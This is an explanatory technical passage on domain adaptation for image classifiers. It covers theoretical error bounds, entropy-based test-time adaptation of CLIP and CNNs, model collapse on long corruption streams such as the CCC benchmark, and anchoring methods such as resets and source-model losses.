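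Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied how much a learner can achieve with labelled training images and unlabelled new ones. They considered three assumptions:

- The old and new images have similar distributions.
- Some classifier of the kind being trained has a low error on both.
- The correct label for each image stays the same.

They proved that fixed labels guarantee nothing unless both of the other assumptions also hold. The new sensor breaks the assumption of similar images, and a different toy case breaks the assumption of a shared good classifier. In this case, each image has a whole-number brightness between 1 and 1,000. All training images have even values and show pedestrians, and all new images have odd values and show cyclists. A classifier that can only set a brightness threshold can barely tell the two sets apart. It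 learns to answer "pedestrian" for every image and is wrong on every new one, even though the label for each brightness value never changed.

Bounds on the error make these conditions quantitative. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, of a course at Columbia University, presents one by Ben-David and co-authors. Without its term for the size of the training set, it reads

$$R_T \le R_S + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\,\lvert f_S(x) - f_T(x)\rvert + d_{TV}(S,T)$$

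Here $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the errors on the training and new images, and $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the two labelling rules. The last term, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. The middle term is zero when the labels are fixed. If a model has an error of 5% on the training images and one new image in ten comes from the unfamiliar sensor, the distance is 0.1 and the error on the new images is at most 15%. If all the new images come from that sensor, the distance is 1 and the bound doesn't limit the error.

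Total variation counts every difference between the images, including ones that don't matter to a classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a gentler measure, the discrepancy distance. For classification it is

$$\mathrm{disc}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h'} \big\lvert P_S(h \ne h') - P_T(h \ne h') \big\rvert,$$

the largest change, over all pairs of classifiers, in how often the two disagree. Disagreement can be measured without labels, so in principle an engineer could estimate this distance from unlabelled images. The matching bound is

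$$R_T(h) \le P_S(h \ne h_S^*) + \mathrm{disc}(S,T) + \epsilon,$$

where $h_S^*$ is the best classifier for the training images. The term $\epsilon$ adds the error of the best possible classifier on the new images to the rate at which it disagrees with $h_S^*$ on the old ones. Suppose that the model differs from $h_S^*$ on 2% of the training images and the discrepancy is 6%. If $\epsilon$ is 3%, the error is at most 11%, and if $\epsilon$ is 40%, the bound rises to 48%. An engineer can't tell which of these applies without labels for some new images.

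### When unlabelled images do help

Overlap between the training images and those met in use is one condition that restores a guarantee. If every kind of image met in use also occurs in the labelled training set, however rarely, the training set already includes its correct label. Engineers can then weight each training image by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. If fog makes up 1% of the training images and 50% of those in use, each foggy training image gets a weight of 50 and each clear one a weight of about 0.5.

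Without enough overlap, reweighting is risky. Ben-David and colleagues show that the available data can look the same for two tasks, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. Even with overlap, according to Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled images from the new conditions, so such images provably help there.

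Two photographs are almost never identical, so in practice the overlap between labelled and unlabelled images has to come from the encoder. If the encoder gives a pedestrian in fog nearly the same vector as one in sunshine, labels from the sunny images still apply to the foggy ones. This is also the argument for broad pretraining.

Unlabelled images can also help correct the model's predictions when the classes form clusters. Suppose that in fog the image vectors form well-separated clusters, each cluster contains one class, and the source model labels more than half of every cluster correctly. Giving all the images in a cluster their most common predicted label then makes every prediction correct. If the model recognizes 60 of the 100 pedestrians in a cluster, accuracy on that cluster rises from 60% to 100%.

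But if the model recognizes only 40 and calls the other 60 cyclists, the same vote lowers accuracy from 40% to zero. Unlabelled images can show the clusters but not whether the model is right about most of each one. Memories and entropy updates also spread the model's confident predictions to similar images, and they depend on much the same conditions. Heavy corruption undermines these conditions because it makes the model wrong more often and pushes CLIP's image vectors closer together.

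### Entropy follows accuracy across batches

These proofs concern the worst case, and real shifts may be milder. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.929 between the entropy of CLIP's predictions on a batch and the share of images it labelled correctly. The correlation with the top class's probability was almost as strong, at 0.916. Squaring the entropy correlation shows that a linear fit on entropy accounts for 86% of the variation in batch accuracy. An operator could reasonably treat a rise in average entropy as a warning that accuracy has fallen.

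Such a correlation is much less informative about single images. In this invented example, every confident prediction has an entropy of 0.2 and every uncertain one has an entropy of 1.5.

| Batch of 100 images | Confident predictions | Correct among these | Hesitant predictions | Correct among these | Average entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 76 | 20 | 10 | 0.46 | 86 |
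| Light fog | 50 | 42 | 50 | 22 | 0.85 | 64 |
| Heavy fog | 20 | 12 | 80 | 24 | 1.24 | 36 |

Across the three batches, the correlation between average entropy and accuracy is −0.998. Yet in heavy fog, 8 of the 20 confident predictions are wrong. An entropy filter would keep only these 20 images, so 40% of the labels the model learns from would be wrong. Average entropy doesn't show this because it mostly reflects how many predictions are confident, and confident predictions are less reliable in heavy fog than in clear weather.

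Entropy does carry some information about individual views of an image, since filtering views by entropy produced gains in TPT and TPS. When Huang and colleagues ranked the views by top probability instead, the accuracy of TPS on ImageNet-A fell slightly, from 58.47% to 56.89%. Unlike top probability, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. For example, it is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but 0.95 for 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

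Ranking views requires only that more confident ones be right more often. A fixed threshold, such as EATA's, also requires a given entropy to correspond to the same accuracy over time. This is doubtful, because every adaptation method in Sheng and colleagues' test made CLIP's probabilities less accurate. Suppose a group of images has top probabilities of 0.7, and 70% of their predicted labels are right. If adaptation raises the probabilities to 0.9 without changing any labels, the images will pass a threshold of 0.85, but 30% of the labels will still be wrong. A correlation can't reveal this problem, because adding the same amount to every probability wouldn't change the correlation.

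Correlation is also a less reliable guide once a method minimizes entropy, because low entropy may then result from the updates rather than from clear images.

### When image vectors move away from the text prototypes

Updating CLIP's image encoder can change its predictions even if the text encoder stays frozen. Freezing the text encoder keeps the prototype for "pedestrian" in place throughout adaptation, which seems to be a safeguard that ordinary classifiers lack. But the prediction depends on the distance between the prototype and the image vector, and the update can move the image vector.

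Suppose a patch of a foggy image shows a pedestrian, and its cosine similarity is 0.27 to "pedestrian" and 0.25 to "road". At a temperature of 0.01, the odds are 7.4 to 1 for "pedestrian" and the entropy is 0.37. After many updates, the cosines are 0.24 and 0.29. The prediction is now wrong, with odds of 148 to 1 for "road", but the entropy, which the method minimizes, has fallen to 0.04.

Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, observed this kind of drift in practice. In open-vocabulary segmentation, the user supplies the class names as text and the model assigns one to every part of the image. Their CLIP-based model compares each patch's vector with the text prototypes. They adapted it with MLMP, an entropy-based method designed to reset the model for each batch, but they let the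 changes build up over a stream of corrupted photographs with 20 classes.

At the start, nearly all 20 classes each received more than 1% of the patches, but by step 500 only one to three did. Doloriel and colleagues also recorded which prototype the source model had chosen for each patch. During adaptation, the patch vectors became less similar to the chosen prototypes and more similar to the others. The text encoder was frozen, so changes on the image side alone caused this loss of alignment.

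Their method, DAF, adds two losses to the entropy loss. The diversity loss counters the shrinking list of classes. With $Q$ image crops of $N$ patches each, the average predicted probability of class $c$ is

$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{QN}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(c \mid x_{q,i}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sum_c \bar p(c)\log \bar p(c)$$

Minimizing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ maximizes the entropy of the average prediction, while the ordinary loss minimizes the average entropy of the individual predictions. If the model is certain that one patch is road and another is sky, each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of 0.69. If it is certain that both are road, the average also has an entropy of 0, which the diversity loss penalizes.

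The diversity loss can also push the model away from a correct answer, for example on an empty motorway, where most patches really are road and sky. Doloriel and colleagues describe the loss as a soft constraint and assume that the original list of classes still suits the images. Neither entropy depends on which class is which, so if the model swapped "pedestrian" and "cyclist" everywhere, both values would stay the same.

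The anchor loss does depend on which class is which. DAF keeps a frozen copy of the source model and notes the class $a$ that this copy assigns to each patch. Let $s_c$ be the cosine with prototype $c$ divided by the temperature. For one patch and $C$ classes, the loss is

$$\max(0,\; s_a^{\text{src}} - s_a^{\text{adapt}}) + \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \ne a}\max(0,\; s_c^{\text{adapt}} - s_c^{\text{src}})$$

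The first part penalizes a move away from the assigned prototype, and the sum penalizes moves towards the others. For the foggy patch, the "pedestrian" score fell from 27 to 24 and the "road" score rose from 25 to 29, so the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. If the "pedestrian" score had risen and the "road" score had fallen, the penalty would be zero.

This anchor's only information about the correct label for a foggy patch comes from the source model's original predictions, so it preserves that model's mistakes along with its correct answers. The foggy pedestrian from the first section had scores of 23 for "pedestrian", 24 for "cyclist" and 20 for "car", so the frozen copy would assign "cyclist". An update that corrected the scores to 25, 23 and 20 would receive a penalty of 1 + 2/2 = 2. Doloriel and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may become too conservative when a large shift makes the source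 model's assignments unreliable. Still, DAF stayed stable on streams where entropy minimization alone collapsed, so the anchor does protect the link between images and words.

### When the labels themselves change

When the meaning of the labels changes, anchoring a model to its source preserves the old meanings that need to change. The operator must say what the new labels mean and usually provide some examples. Lamaakal and colleagues built SemReWrite, a method that takes both as input, and EvoShift-Bench, a benchmark to test it.

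EvoShift-Bench keeps each image and its original detailed annotation fixed and changes only the rule that turns annotations into labels. For example, "husky" and "malamute" may merge into "northern dog", or "vehicle" may split into "car" and "truck". The images come from ImageNet, DomainNet, the wildlife collection iNaturalist and CUB-200, a collection of 200 kinds of bird. For the bird images, the rule can also redraw class boundaries by changing which features, such as wing colour, decide the label. Other tests add a class, redefine part of the class list, return to an earlier definition, or change labels and appearance together.

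Overall accuracy would mix up learning the new rule with keeping the old knowledge that still holds, so Lamaakal and colleagues measure the two separately. Rewrite accuracy (RA) is the accuracy on images whose correct label has changed, and preservation accuracy (PA) is the accuracy on the rest. The selective revision score combines them as a harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{SRS} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{RA}\cdot\mathrm{PA}}{\mathrm{RA}+\mathrm{PA}}$$

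A model with 100% preservation and 20% rewriting scores 33, whereas a plain average would give 60. Another metric, obsolete retention, measures how strongly outdated labels persist in the predictions.

SemReWrite starts from the old and new text descriptions, unlabelled images and, by default, four newly labelled images per changed concept. It then works as follows:

1. It classifies each image with the old and the new text prototypes and measures how much the predictions differ.
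2. A small network, trained on the labelled examples, estimates whether the image's label has changed. SemReWrite combines this estimate with the difference from step 1 into a number $a(x)$ between 0 and 1.
3. It changes the image's vector $h$ to $h + a(x)\,UV^\top h$, rescaled to length one, where $U$ and $V$ are thin trained matrices like those in LoRA. Images with $a(x)$ near 0 keep almost the same vector.
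4. Training rewards the new labels, penalizes the outdated ones, and holds predictions for unchanged concepts close to those of the old model, mostly on images with a low $a(x)$.

Both encoders stay frozen, but small learned corrections can shift the new text prototypes.

| Method | Rewrite accuracy (%) | Preservation accuracy (%) | Obsolete retention (lower is better) | Revision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
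| Old model | 51.6 | 94.2 | 41.8 | 66.7 |
| New descriptions only | 65.8 | 92.5 | 29.7 | 76.9 |
| StatA | 72.8 | 90.2 | 26.8 | 80.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.7 | 80.1 | 13.6 | 82.3 |
| LoRA | 83.6 | 84.9 | 14.8 | 84.2 |
| SemReWrite | 88.9 | 93.4 | 7.9 | 91.1 |

New descriptions alone raised rewrite accuracy by 14 points with no labelled images. StatA, a test-time method from Zanella and colleagues that needs no labels, scored 7 points higher still. It presumably also started from the new descriptions. If so, unlabelled images can help once the new meaning has been described in words. Full fine-tuning learned the new rule better but lost 14 points of preservation accuracy, which is accuracy on images whose labels had not changed. As the number of labelled examples per concept rose from one to 16, full fine-tuning's preservation accuracy fell from 84.8% to 74.2%, while SemReWrite's stayed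 above 92%. Without the estimate of which images are affected, SemReWrite's preservation accuracy dropped to 82.2%, so most of its advantage on this measure comes from limiting the change to those images.

The ranking of the methods is probably more trustworthy than the absolute accuracies, some of which seem inconsistent. The old model gets 51.6% of the changed images right, although its old label is, by construction, wrong for all of them. In a test with five successive revisions, overall accuracy after the first revision is 88.7%, below both the rewrite accuracy of 89.2% and the preservation accuracy of 93.5%. An accuracy computed over both groups together would have to lie between those two.

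The approach also fails when the new distinction isn't visible. Lamaakal and colleagues give the example of separating private from commercial vehicles by their legal registration. If the two kinds of vehicle look alike, no number of labelled photographs can teach a model to tell them apart.

### Asking for a few labels

In practice, people can avoid these impossibility results by labelling a few of the new images. In the scooter example, one correctly labelled rider shows which world the cameras are in. If annotators are wrong 10% of the time, the majority of three independent labels gives the right answer 97% of the time. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) supports combining a few new labels with many old ones, and derives how much weight each set should get from the sizes of the two sets, the distance between their images and the complexity of the classifier.

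*Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* applies the idea to a stream. Its method, ACTOR, works beside a frozen CLIP model or an existing adaptation method, and can request labels for up to 10% of the images. It must give its prediction first, so a label can only help with later images. For each image it does the following:

1. If the prediction has low entropy, it keeps the prediction.
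2. Otherwise, it finds the two most similar images among those already labelled. If both have the same label and their average cosine with the new image is high enough, it adopts that label.
3. If not, it keeps the original prediction and requests a label for future use.
4. Once the budget has run out and the check in step 2 fails, it adopts the label of the most similar stored image only if that label is among the model's five most likely classes.

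Requiring two matching neighbours keeps one unusual image from misleading the system. With the mid-sized CLIP model, ACTOR raised average accuracy on ten datasets of mostly specialized classes from 61.94% to 70.67%. It also raised TDA's accuracy there from 68.14% to 72.66%. Gradient-based prompt-training methods given the same labels scored about 2.5 points lower than ACTOR on average over 15 datasets.

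The gains on appearance shift were smaller. On the four shifted versions of ImageNet, ACTOR raised plain CLIP's accuracy from 58.47% to 60.54%. Most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 44.05% to 50.29%, while on ImageNet-V2 it fell by 0.11 points. One likely reason is that ImageNet-V2 has fewer labels per class. It has 10,000 images in 1,000 classes, so a 10% labelling budget gives an average of one label per class, and two matching neighbours are rare. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 images per class, so the same budget gives about five labels for each.

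Labelling ten per cent of the images from a camera that takes ten a second would also require 3,600 labels an hour. Many of these images would be near-duplicates, so fewer labels could be enough for a car, but someone would still have to provide them while the fog lasts. ACTOR suits a wildlife survey or a factory inspection line better, where an expert is available and the same classes return for months.

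ACTOR also requests labels only for uncertain images, so it never checks the confident mistakes that entropy does not reveal. An operator can find these by sending a random sample of confident predictions to the annotators. If 10% of confident predictions are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one error.

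## How repeated adaptation goes wrong over long streams

Confident mistakes do more harm when a method learns from them, because each update also affects predictions on later images. The damage is often small over a few hundred images, but after thousands the model can end up giving almost every image one of the same few labels.

### From one mistake to a collapsed model

This failure is collapse, and it builds up in a loop:

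1. The model makes a confident mistake, for example by labelling a distant pedestrian in haze as a cyclist.
2. The update raises the score of "cyclist" through parameters that all images share.
3. More images now come out as cyclists, including some that the model used to get right.
4. The next batch contains more false evidence for "cyclist", so the next update pushes further in the same direction.

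A small example shows the loop getting stronger. Let $s$ measure body shape, with values of 3 and 1 for a near and a distant pedestrian, and −3 and −1 for a near and a distant cyclist. The margin of "pedestrian" over "cyclist" is $m = s + b$, where $b$ is a shift shared by all images. An entropy step pushes each margin by $m\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "pedestrian". Because the images share $b$, their pushes on it add up. The first row shows clear weather. Haze then lowers $b$ to −1.5, and the updates change it from there.

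| Shared shift $b$ | Images labelled "cyclist" | Probability of "cyclist" for the distant pedestrian | Total push on $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 4 | 0.27 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 3 of 4 | 0.62 | −0.118 |
| −2.5 | 3 of 4 | 0.82 | −0.228 |
| −3.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.92 | −0.351 |

In clear weather, the pushes from the four images cancel. In haze, they add up to a net push toward "cyclist", which triples by the time the model no longer recognises either pedestrian. The net push fades later, once the model is certain of every prediction, but it never changes direction, so adapting further on the same four images can't correct the model.

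An operator can watch for this without labels. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) average the logits over a batch, turn the averages into probabilities $\hat p_c$, and compute the concentration $\sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c$. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from −6.9, when the predictions cover all classes evenly, to 0, when they all fall on one. On a hard long stream, they found a correlation of 0.88 between concentration and accuracy, which must be the absolute value, since accuracy falls as concentration rises. A motorway full of cars also raises the concentration, so a high value doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

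Forgetting is a different failure, in which the model loses abilities it had at deployment. After weeks of adapting to fog, a model may label foggy streets well but sunny ones worse than before, while still predicting every class. A collapsed model fails in fog too. The distinction matters for repair because a model that has only forgotten still makes mostly correct predictions in fog and may relearn sunny streets when the sun returns, whereas nearly all the predictions a collapsed model would relearn from are wrong.

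### The CCC benchmark

In the early 2020s, the usual long test was a stream of 750,000 images that combined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at full severity. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argued that this stream was too short to distinguish a stable method from one that was slowly getting worse, and that abrupt jumps between easy and hard corruptions hid the trend in performance. They built CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions) to fix both problems.

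Every image in CCC carries up to two corruptions. One fades while the other grows, in steps of a quarter of a severity level, so that zoom blur, for example, gradually turns into snow. To keep the difficulty constant during the change, CCC uses the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50, measured on 5,000 photographs under every pair of corruptions and severities, or 463 million corrupted images in total. The generator chooses each step so that this accuracy stays close to a target of 34% (CCC-Easy), 17% (CCC-Medium) or 2% (CCC-Hard). Each difficulty level has nine runs, one for each combination of three speeds of change and three orders of corruption.

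A run lasts 7.5 million images, which a camera taking ten images a second would record in almost nine days. That is long for a benchmark but much shorter than the time a car is in use. The images come from only 50,000 photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times with a different crop and corruption.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50. The first column of figures is for the older stream of 750,000 images.

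| Method | Older stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalization statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy below that of the unadapted model, which is broader than defining it as predicting only a few classes. By this definition, six of the eight published methods they tested collapsed on at least one difficulty level. The exceptions were EATA and a method that only recalculates normalization statistics, keeping nothing from one batch to the next. Tent starts from the same recalculated statistics, so its learned updates lowered its accuracy on CCC-Easy by 38.7 points.

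An operator who chose the method with the highest score in the older stream's column would have chosen EATA without its penalty, which gets about one image in a hundred right on CCC-Medium.

EATA's success didn't carry over to every architecture. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium and 8.6% on CCC-Hard, while the same model without adaptation scored 42.0% and 22.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to EATA, because Press and colleagues estimated the importance of each parameter from the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream, while the official code uses clean images. Doubling the strength of EATA's penalty on changing the weights lowered accuracy on CCC-Medium to 16.5%. A penalty that held the weights at their source values would have kept accuracy at 42.0%, so the updates were probably overshooting.

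These results are from 2023, and none of the models was CLIP-style. A simple baseline that resets the model at regular intervals outscored every method in the table. Lim and colleagues have since used CCC to compare their own method with 15 others, including that baseline, SAR, ViDA and several newer methods. They report a 44% improvement over the best earlier result on CCC-Hard, which is presumably a relative gain, given how few images any method gets right there.

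### Failure without a favourite class

Press and colleagues also reproduced the failure in a small model consisting of a normalization layer and a linear classifier. Tent adjusts only the normalization layer's two scales. The data are points in a plane, in two classes separated along one direction. Corruption rotates the points slightly and adds noise, mostly perpendicular to that direction.

With moderate noise, accuracy rises and stays high. With stronger noise, it rises at first and then falls, because giving more weight to the noisy direction makes the scores larger and so lowers entropy. The condition never changes during the experiment, and every update uses all 300,000 points, so neither changing weather nor unlucky batches can explain the failure.

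The classifier has no offset and the data are centred, so it still assigns about half the points to each class at the end. A check for predictions concentrating in one class would therefore miss this failure. Weight size is no better as a warning. When EATA ran without its penalty on CCC-Medium, the adapted weights kept growing, but the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed.

### CLIP without resets

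Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues (2025) argue that minimizing entropy suits CLIP poorly because CLIP was trained to compare images with captions, and that this mismatch makes pseudo-labels drift and predictions collapse onto a few classes. To test this danger, Huang and colleagues stopped TPT from restoring its prompt after each image, ran it through the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, and recorded accuracy in windows of 500 images.

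Accuracy was 50.6% in the first window, above unadapted CLIP's overall accuracy of 47.9%. It fell to 10.8% in the fourth window and 8.8% in the fifth, and ended at 3.3%. Resetting the prompt at various intermediate intervals did not stop the decline, and longer intervals made it worse.

Huang and colleagues isolated the cause in a second experiment. Before each update, they used the true labels to select views of the image that the model classified correctly, and let TPT learn only from those. They then replaced some of these views with misclassified views of the same image. TPT used its usual entropy loss throughout, with no resets.

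| Accuracy (%) in window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT without resets | 50.6 | 41.2 | 17.4 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Correct views only | 64.1 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 65.8 |
| 20% replaced by wrong views | 64.2 | 62.6 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 63.6 |
| 50% replaced by wrong views | 29.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| HisTPT | 49.8 | 49.4 | 46.8 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 51.8 |

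When only correct views were used, 7,500 consecutive entropy updates did no damage, so neither the loss nor the number of steps is enough to cause collapse. The prompt recovered from some wrong views, but stopped recovering once their share passed a threshold between 20% and 50%. An operator could not select views this way, because doing so requires the labels.

HisTPT, a variant that also carries its prompt forward but draws on a memory of earlier images, stayed stable. However, it averaged only about the same as unadapted CLIP over the whole stream.

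### Why some streams do no damage

Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse. They ran a WideResNet through 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C without resetting it, in blocks of 32 from six severe corruptions. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy on it had risen from 74.37% to 76.37%. On motion blur, it rose from 86.52% to 86.67%.

The rise may make Tent look better than it is. Recalculated statistics alone scored 72.46% both times Gaussian noise appeared and 85.94% both times motion blur appeared. These exact matches suggest that the stream repeated the same images in the same batches, so Tent would already have learned from them. The absence of a decline is still evidence, and four differences could explain why this stream did no harm.

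The stream included only 256 updates. TPT without resets still averaged 50.6% over its first 500, so a test this short would not have shown its collapse. EATA without its penalty reached its best accuracy on individual corruptions after about 200 updates and then declined slowly. Guha Majumdar and Saha list longer streams as untested. But the short stream can't fully explain the lack of collapse, because Tent also didn't collapse when Press and colleagues ran it on severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions for 100 million images.

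The number of classes may affect how easily a model drifts towards predicting one of them. In a batch of 64 images, each of CIFAR-10's ten classes appears about six times, so images from the other nine classes counteract a drift towards one class in the same update. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at least 936 are missing from every batch, and no image in the batch counteracts a drift away from them. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies varied the number of classes by itself.

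Adaptation seems less likely to fail when the model's predictions are accurate at the start. With new statistics, the WideResNet classifies 79.6% of images correctly at the highest severity, so most of the predictions that Tent learns from are correct. ResNet-50 classifies 27.9% correctly on CCC-Medium. CCC varies the difficulty while keeping the classes fixed, and EATA without its penalty keeps working on the easy level but fails on the other two. Huang and colleagues' experiment with wrong views also supports this pattern. Still, moderately good starting accuracy doesn't always prevent collapse, since TPT collapsed from about 50% and Tent collapsed on CCC-Easy.

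Learning rate is the hardest difference to judge. Guha Majumdar and Saha, whose run was stable, set Tent's rate to 0.001, nominally higher than the 0.00025 that Press and colleagues used. But the two teams used different optimizers, which turn the same rate into steps of different sizes. Huang and colleagues used 0.005 for TPT's prompt and 0.0001 for CLIP's normalization layers. The normalization updates carried over from batch to batch and still raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C.

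Other settings can matter as much as the rate. When Press and colleagues raised EATA's entropy threshold from $0.4 \ln 1000$ to $0.7 \ln 1000$, so that it also adapted on less certain images, EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance on all three levels of CCC. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, found settings very hard to choose because the effect of each batch depends on the batches before it. A setting that works for the first hour of fog may therefore fail after a week of mixed weather. *Persistent Test-Time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* analyses a simplified classifier and attributes gradual decline to properties of both the data and the algorithm.

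### What theory says about many small steps

Gradual change should help, because a model that works in light fog can label images in slightly thicker fog and then train on those labels. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies this procedure. It starts with a classifier trained on labelled images, uses it to label images from the next condition, trains a new classifier on those labels, and repeats.

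One experiment tested self-training on American school yearbook portraits, with gender as the label. A classifier trained on portraits from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on portraits from those years but 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy on them to 77%, while self-training through the intervening years in order raised it to 84%.

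Their theory covers linear classifiers with two classes. It assumes that some good classifier exists for every condition, that class frequencies stay fixed, and that no image moves further than $\rho$ in one step, where $\rho$ is smaller than the margin $1/R$ between the images and the decision boundary. Let $L_0$ be the initial loss, which is at least as large as the error rate, and $n$ the number of unlabelled images per step. After $T$ steps,

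$$L_T \le \beta^{\,T+1}\left(L_0 + \frac{c}{\sqrt n}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{2}{1-\rho R},$$

where $c$ grows only very slowly with $T$. If each step covers a fifth of the margin, $\beta$ is 2.5. With unlimited images and an initial loss of 1%, the bound is 6% after one step, 39% after three and more than 100% after five, at which point it says nothing. Smaller steps barely help because $\beta$ never falls below 2.

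Kumar and colleagues showed that the growth is more than an artefact of the proof by constructing sequences in which the loss can double every two steps, even with unlimited unlabelled images. Each new classifier learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were correct labels and adds some of its own. The loss stays at zero if the first classifier makes no mistakes and the classes stay well separated, so the growth comes from the initial errors.

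Under the theory, gradual change helps when each image differs only slightly from the last, as when fog slowly thickens. If fully foggy images instead become more common among clear ones, some images go from clear to fully foggy in one step. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, gradual self-training did not help in this second case.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential growth with a sum. With $\varepsilon_0$ for the initial error and $\Delta$ for the average distance between neighbouring conditions, their bound on the final error is

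$$\varepsilon_0 + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

The initial error now counts once instead of being multiplied at every step. The product $T\Delta$ is the length of the path from the first condition to the last, so ten steps of 0.1 contribute as much as a hundred steps of 0.01. As the number of steps increases, the last term shrinks but $T/\sqrt n$ grows, which implies that an intermediate number of steps is best. The team's experiments supported this, and *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses the same analysis to guide the choice of intermediate conditions.

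This is consistent with the doubling example, because a loss that doubles from a small value can stay below a steadily rising line for many steps. But the new bound doesn't show that adapting helps, because a model that never adapts has a guarantee at least as good. Wang and colleagues' proof starts from a lemma that the error of any fixed classifier changes by at most a constant times the distance between two conditions. Applied to the source classifier, the lemma bounds its final error by $\varepsilon_0$ plus a constant times the direct distance from the first condition to the last, which is never longer than the path. The evidence that adapting helps comes from experiments such as the one on yearbook portraits.

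The bound also grows with the total shift along the stream. A car that drives through fog, rain and night and then back into sunshine ends in the conditions it started in, but $T\Delta$ has grown the whole way. Continual test-time adaptation also uses few images per step. TPT updates on one image at a time, so $n = 1$ and the term $T/\sqrt n$ is simply the number of updates, which, up to a constant, reaches an error of 100% after the first image.

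## What can anchor a model that keeps adapting

In gradual self-training, errors build up because each new model learns only from the one before it. An anchor is something that limits how far the model can drift and that the updates change only slowly or not at all. The main kinds differ in what they hold fixed and in their drawbacks.

| Anchor | What it holds fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The source weights, to which the model returns | The model must relearn what it loses |
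| Fixed teacher | The model that supplies the training targets | A second model to run, whose errors the student can copy |
| Limit on movement | Important weights, or the directions in which features can change | Slower adaptation |
| Outside reference | Text prototypes or a separate model | Extra computation, and any errors in the reference |

### Returning to the source weights

RDumb, a simple baseline from Press and colleagues, is EATA without its weight penalty, and it resets all adapted parameters to their source values after every 1,000 updates. An error in the adapted parameters therefore can't last longer than 1,000 updates. With batches of 64, that is 64,000 images, or about 1 hour 47 minutes for a camera that takes ten images a second.

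Resets sacrifice little accuracy because this kind of adaptation is fast. EATA without its penalty reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, a fifth of the way to the next reset. Press and colleagues chose the reset interval using four corruptions they kept out of the main tests. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000, so the exact interval mattered little on that stream as long as it wasn't too short.

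On CCC, the long benchmark of gradually changing corruptions, ResNet-50 reached 38.9% accuracy on the medium level and 9.6% on the hard level with RDumb, compared with 35.4% and 8.7% with EATA. The difference was larger for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which was less accurate with EATA than without adaptation. RDumb raised its accuracy on CCC-Medium from 42.0% to 50.2%. But resets don't guarantee a gain, because the updates between them can do harm. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

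### Resetting part of the model when predictions concentrate

A fixed schedule can reset a model that is working well or leave a failing one running. ASR (Adaptive and Selective Reset), from Lim and colleagues, uses the model's predictions to decide when to reset and how much. For each batch $t$:

1. ASR computes the concentration of the batch's predictions, $\mathcal{C}_t = \sum_c \hat p_{t,c} \log \hat p_{t,c}$, which rises as they gather on a few classes.
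2. It compares $\mathcal{C}_t$ with a running average of earlier values, $\bar{\mathcal{C}}_{t-1}$, and triggers a reset if $\mathcal{C}_t > \bar{\mathcal{C}}_{t-1}$.
3. If it resets, it returns a share $r_t$ of the layers to their source values, starting from the output:
$$r_t = r_0 + \lambda_r\,(\mathcal{C}_t - \bar{\mathcal{C}}_{t-1}),$$
with a maximum of 1. The running average then goes back to a high starting value.
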